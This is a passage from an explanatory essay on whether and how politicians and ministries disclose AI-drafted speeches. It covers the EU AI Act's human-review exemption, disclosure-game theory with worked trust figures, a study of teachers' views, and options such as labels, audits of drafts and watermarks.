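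A published text is exempt from the rule if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and if a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's standard for review, somebody who knows the subject must examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the spelling or giving quick approval isn't enough.

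The obligation in Article 50(4) took effect on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers had amended the Act shortly before, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus, but they didn't delay this obligation. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising*, the package postponed only one transparency duty: companies whose AI systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output in a form that software can read.

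A voluntary code of practice gives deployers a recognized way to show they comply. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the code came out on 10 June 2026 and that the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate in July. Deployers who don't sign can comply by other means but may have to answer more questions from regulators.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The Act lets each member state decide how far such fines apply to its own public bodies, so a ministry may risk much less than a company.

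### A minister's speech, step by step

Suppose a health minister in an EU country is giving a speech on hospital funding. A ministry speechwriter gives a chatbot a page of notes, and the chatbot writes the speech. The minister reads it aloud at a conference, and the ministry posts the text on its website. The European Commission's guidelines give no example of an AI-drafted speech that a person delivers, so the second step below is an inference from their definitions.

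1. The ministry is the deployer, because the speechwriter used the chatbot under its authority. The speechwriter has no separate duty. If the ministry had bought the speech from an outside agency and had no say in whether the agency used AI, the ministry would probably not be the deployer.

2. The minister can probably deliver the speech without a notice. The guidelines treat text as something people read and audio as something they hear. Article 50(4) does cover AI-generated audio, but only if it is a deepfake, and the minister is speaking in person.

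3. The version on the website is a published text about public services. It needs a label that readers can see when they first open it, unless the exception applies.

4. Officials who understand hospital funding can meet the first condition of the exception by examining the argument and checking the figures. The speechwriter's own reading might be enough if the speechwriter knows the subject that well.

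5. The ministry meets the second condition by taking legal responsibility for the publication. The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find, for instance in the website's legal notice. The ministry can then leave out the label.

6. If the press office has a chatbot shorten the approved speech for the website, the exception lapses. Presumably another full review would restore it.

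A recording of the speech wouldn't need a label either, because it shows the minister actually giving it. If the parliament reprinted the text, it would not be a deployer, since it would only be passing on someone else's material.

Karsten Wildberger's AI-assisted speeches and articles came out before August 2026, so the rule didn't apply to them. If the German digital ministry checked its texts as thoroughly as its spokesman suggested, it could publish similar ones today without a label. Bill Oliver's office would have had more trouble in the EU if it had posted his speech with the chatbot's remarks still in it, because those remarks would be strong evidence that nobody had reviewed the text.

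The Act comes closest to the speechwriting view because it requires a label mainly where no competent person has reviewed and accepted the words. But a text can pass this review and still make a minister sound more certain than he is.

The exception also makes a missing label hard to interpret. A reader who finds no label on a ministerial statement can't tell whether people wrote it, AI wrote it and officials reviewed it, or the ministry broke the law. Only the ministry's records would show which, and the reader will rarely see them.

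### Why silence doesn't give senders away

Economic theory suggests that rules like these shouldn't be needed. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why sellers might reveal the quality of their goods voluntarily. If buyers treat silence as a sign of poor quality, every seller except the worst does better by disclosing.

The same reasoning applies to four imaginary legislators. The table shows how much listeners would trust each, on a seven-point scale, if they knew how much AI had written.

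| AI's share of the speech | Trust if listeners knew |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| A little | 5.5 |
| Half | 5.0 |
| All | 4.5 |

If all four stay silent, and listeners know how much AI was used in each of the four speeches but not who gave which, each legislator gets the average, 5.25. The one who used no AI can raise this to 6.0 by saying so. The average for the remaining three then falls to 5.0, so the one who used a little AI discloses it and gets 5.5. The average for the last two falls to 4.75, so the one who used AI for half of the speech discloses that and gets 5.0. The last legislator gets 4.5 with or without disclosure, because listeners can work out how much AI the only silent legislator used.

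This chain depends on listeners being suspicious of silence, but people tend to be too trusting, even when they know a sender is holding something back. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had people play a disclosure game for money and found that receivers didn't think badly enough of silent senders, so senders with bad news often kept it to themselves.

Political audiences know even less than those players, who had read the rules of the game. If listeners are as unsuspecting as Zhu and Molnar's readers, all four legislators get 6.0 by staying silent. Disclosure would lower the second legislator's score by half a point, the third's by a full point and the fourth's by a point and a half, while those who stayed silent would lose nothing.

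The theory also assumes that senders can't lie. A seller can show a buyer a certificate, but a legislator who says "I wrote this myself" has no such proof. AI detectors make too many mistakes to settle whether a single speech was written with AI. A legislator who used no AI therefore gains little from saying so, even when listeners are suspicious, and the chain of disclosures may never start.

### One speech and twenty speeches

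The chance of being caught gives politicians another reason to disclose. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a politician can adopt a standing policy of disclosing AI help, which costs 0.5 points of trust once. If the politician stays silent and someone exposes the AI use, the cost is 1.5 points:

expected cost of silence = chance of exposure × 1.5

Silence has the smaller expected penalty when this is less than 0.5, that is, when the chance of exposure is below one in three.

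Now suppose that each speech has a 3% chance of exposing the politician, through a leftover remark from the chatbot, a talkative aide or a reporter with a detector. For one speech, the expected cost of silence is only 0.045 points. Over 20 speeches, the chance that at least one leads to exposure is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%

and the expected cost rises to about 0.68 points. Silence stops paying at the fourteenth speech.

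The result depends heavily on the two costs.

| Cost of disclosure | Cost of exposure | Silence pays while the chance of exposure is below | It stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% | 14 speeches |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 23 speeches |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 17% | 6 speeches |

The last row most resembles the CDC experiment, in which the agency seemed to lose little by disclosing early and lost about half a point more when it was exposed. A well-known institution may therefore have good reason to disclose early. A new candidate whom voters judge mainly on speeches could be closer to the first two rows.

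The calculation also treats each speech as a separate risk. If the main danger is that a former aide might reveal the office's habits, 20 speeches may be hardly riskier than one. But old speeches stay on the record, and a better detector could expose them years later.

Politicians may stay silent even when the total risk is too high, because they usually decide about one speech at a time. Keeping quiet about the next speech adds at most 0.045 points to the expected loss, while announcing a disclosure policy loses 0.5 points immediately. The announcement also prompts questions about earlier speeches, so someone who has hidden AI help 13 times has less reason to start disclosing than someone who has just taken office. Elections make silence more tempting, since a candidate three weeks from polling day may not care much about exposure next year.

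### What people take disclosure to reveal

Disclosing AI use might do speakers less harm if it answered the questions people actually have. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. Teachers, like spokespeople, speak for an institution. When they write to parents or comment on a pupil's essay, they do so on the school's behalf and have to answer for what they write.

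The teachers were asked to imagine using AI to draft feedback on a weak essay, which they would then edit, and to help mark a short quiz, which they would then check, and to say whether students should be told. One teacher would always tell them, because students already recognized AI-written text. Another expected students to conclude that AI had written everything and that the feedback wouldn't help them. But the second teacher was happy to disclose AI marking that followed a written marking guide, because a teacher could explain how it worked.

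The student cared whether the teacher had read the work. The student accepted AI wording if it expressed the teacher's own judgement, but not feedback the teacher had pasted unread. If the student discovered hidden AI use, they would look for help from someone else.

Farooq and colleagues conclude that people treat disclosure as a sign of whether the teacher reviewed the work. A bare label doesn't show this, so they propose a short statement of what the teacher did, such as the marking guide used and the comments rewritten. Software could draft the statement from a record of the edits, and the teacher would confirm it.

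A ministry could similarly note under a speech that the minister chose the arguments, an AI system drafted the text and the hospitals unit checked the figures. This would answer more of the likely questions than "AI-assisted" does, and it would also document the review that the EU exception requires.

Such a statement may not restore much trust. The study had only one student and no parents, so most of its evidence on how people react is teachers' predictions. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust still fell when senders said a human had reviewed the AI's output. A detailed account might work better than that general assurance, but nobody seems to have tested one on voters.

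Some of the teachers also thought that review was not enough. Several at government schools refused to let AI mark quizzes, even though an answer key would have made the marks easy to check, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort. Eleven of the 13 did not use AI for encouragement or emotional support. One thought parents who discovered that a message was AI-written would decide the school didn't care about their child. A grieving constituent might react the same way to an AI-written letter, however carefully the member had checked it.

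### Ways to design disclosure

Legislatures and ministries have several options besides labeling AI-written text. These differ in what the listener learns, how anyone could check it and who bears the burden.

| Design | What the listener learns | How anyone could check | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on each text | AI had some part in this text | Detectors or hidden marks, both fallible | Honest users, every time |
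| Office-wide policy statement | How the office usually works | Leaks, or detector results for many texts | Offices that admit to heavy use, mostly once |
| Scale of AI help | Roughly how much AI did | Notes and earlier drafts | Heavy users, and staff who record each text |
| Retained drafts open to inspection | Nothing at first, but the full history if someone looks | Reading the drafts | Every office, including those that don't use AI |
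| Ban for some messages | A person wrote this message, if the sender obeyed | Leaks or drafts | Weak writers and offices with few staff |

Requiring a label on each text is the easiest disclosure rule to explain and probably the hardest to make worthwhile for the sender. With the invented figures above, a label on a single speech would have to reduce trust by less than 0.045 points for the sender to do better by disclosing than by staying silent. If most politicians ignored the rule, labels would also leave listeners worse off, because they might assume that a person wrote every unlabeled text.

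An office-wide statement, like the one Joe Allen proposes for the Senedd, avoids repeating the penalty, but an office can describe its habits vaguely. "We sometimes use AI as a drafting aid" would be true whether an office had a chatbot write every speech or used one only twice. A parliament could limit this by making offices choose from fixed categories.

A scale provides such categories, and it could use the four degrees of help set out earlier. A member who only had AI fix the grammar would then avoid the larger penalty for heavier use. But members would also be tempted to choose the category below the true one. Percentages would be worse, because after three rounds of editing nobody could say whether AI had written 40% of a speech or 60%.

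To make its use of AI easier to check, an office could keep its notes, its requests to the chatbot and each draft, which an auditor or journalist could then ask to see. In a similar case in Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* used the freedom of information law in March 2025 to obtain questions that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, including one about which podcasts he should appear on. The law covers government departments but not individual MPs.

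Even rare inspections weaken the incentive to stay silent. If random audits raised the chance of exposure from 3% to 10% per speech, silence would stop being worthwhile at the fourth speech rather than the fourteenth. But staff would know that outsiders might read their drafts. Aides might stop writing down doubts about a policy, or move their chatbot use to private accounts where no auditor would find it. Letters from constituents contain medical and financial details, so an auditor rather than the public would have to inspect drafts of the replies.

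A ban on AI in condolences or personal apologies protects the messages in which AI help does the most harm when recipients know about it. It spares honest senders the choice between a painful label and silence, but violations are as hard to detect as unlabeled AI use. The ban would also achieve little if staff replaced the chatbot with a template. Requiring the member to personally read the constituent's letter and write at least part of the answer would come closer to what the family wants, but would be no easier to enforce.

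Technical marks could make several of these designs easier to check. The AI Act now requires providers to mark the text their systems generate, with exceptions for standard editing and some other cases, and to provide a way to detect the marks. The European Commission asks for marks that survive common alterations, as far as technically feasible. A mark in a file's metadata disappears when someone copies the words into a speech. A watermark in the wording can survive copying, but heavy rewriting weakens it.

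If watermarks work well, anyone will be able to check a posted speech for AI drafting, and hiding it will become riskier. Politicians who write their own speeches will face fewer false accusations. But a watermark can't show whether anyone reviewed the text. A reporter could find one in a minister's statement that legally needed no label, and voters might still feel the minister had been caught hiding the use of AI.
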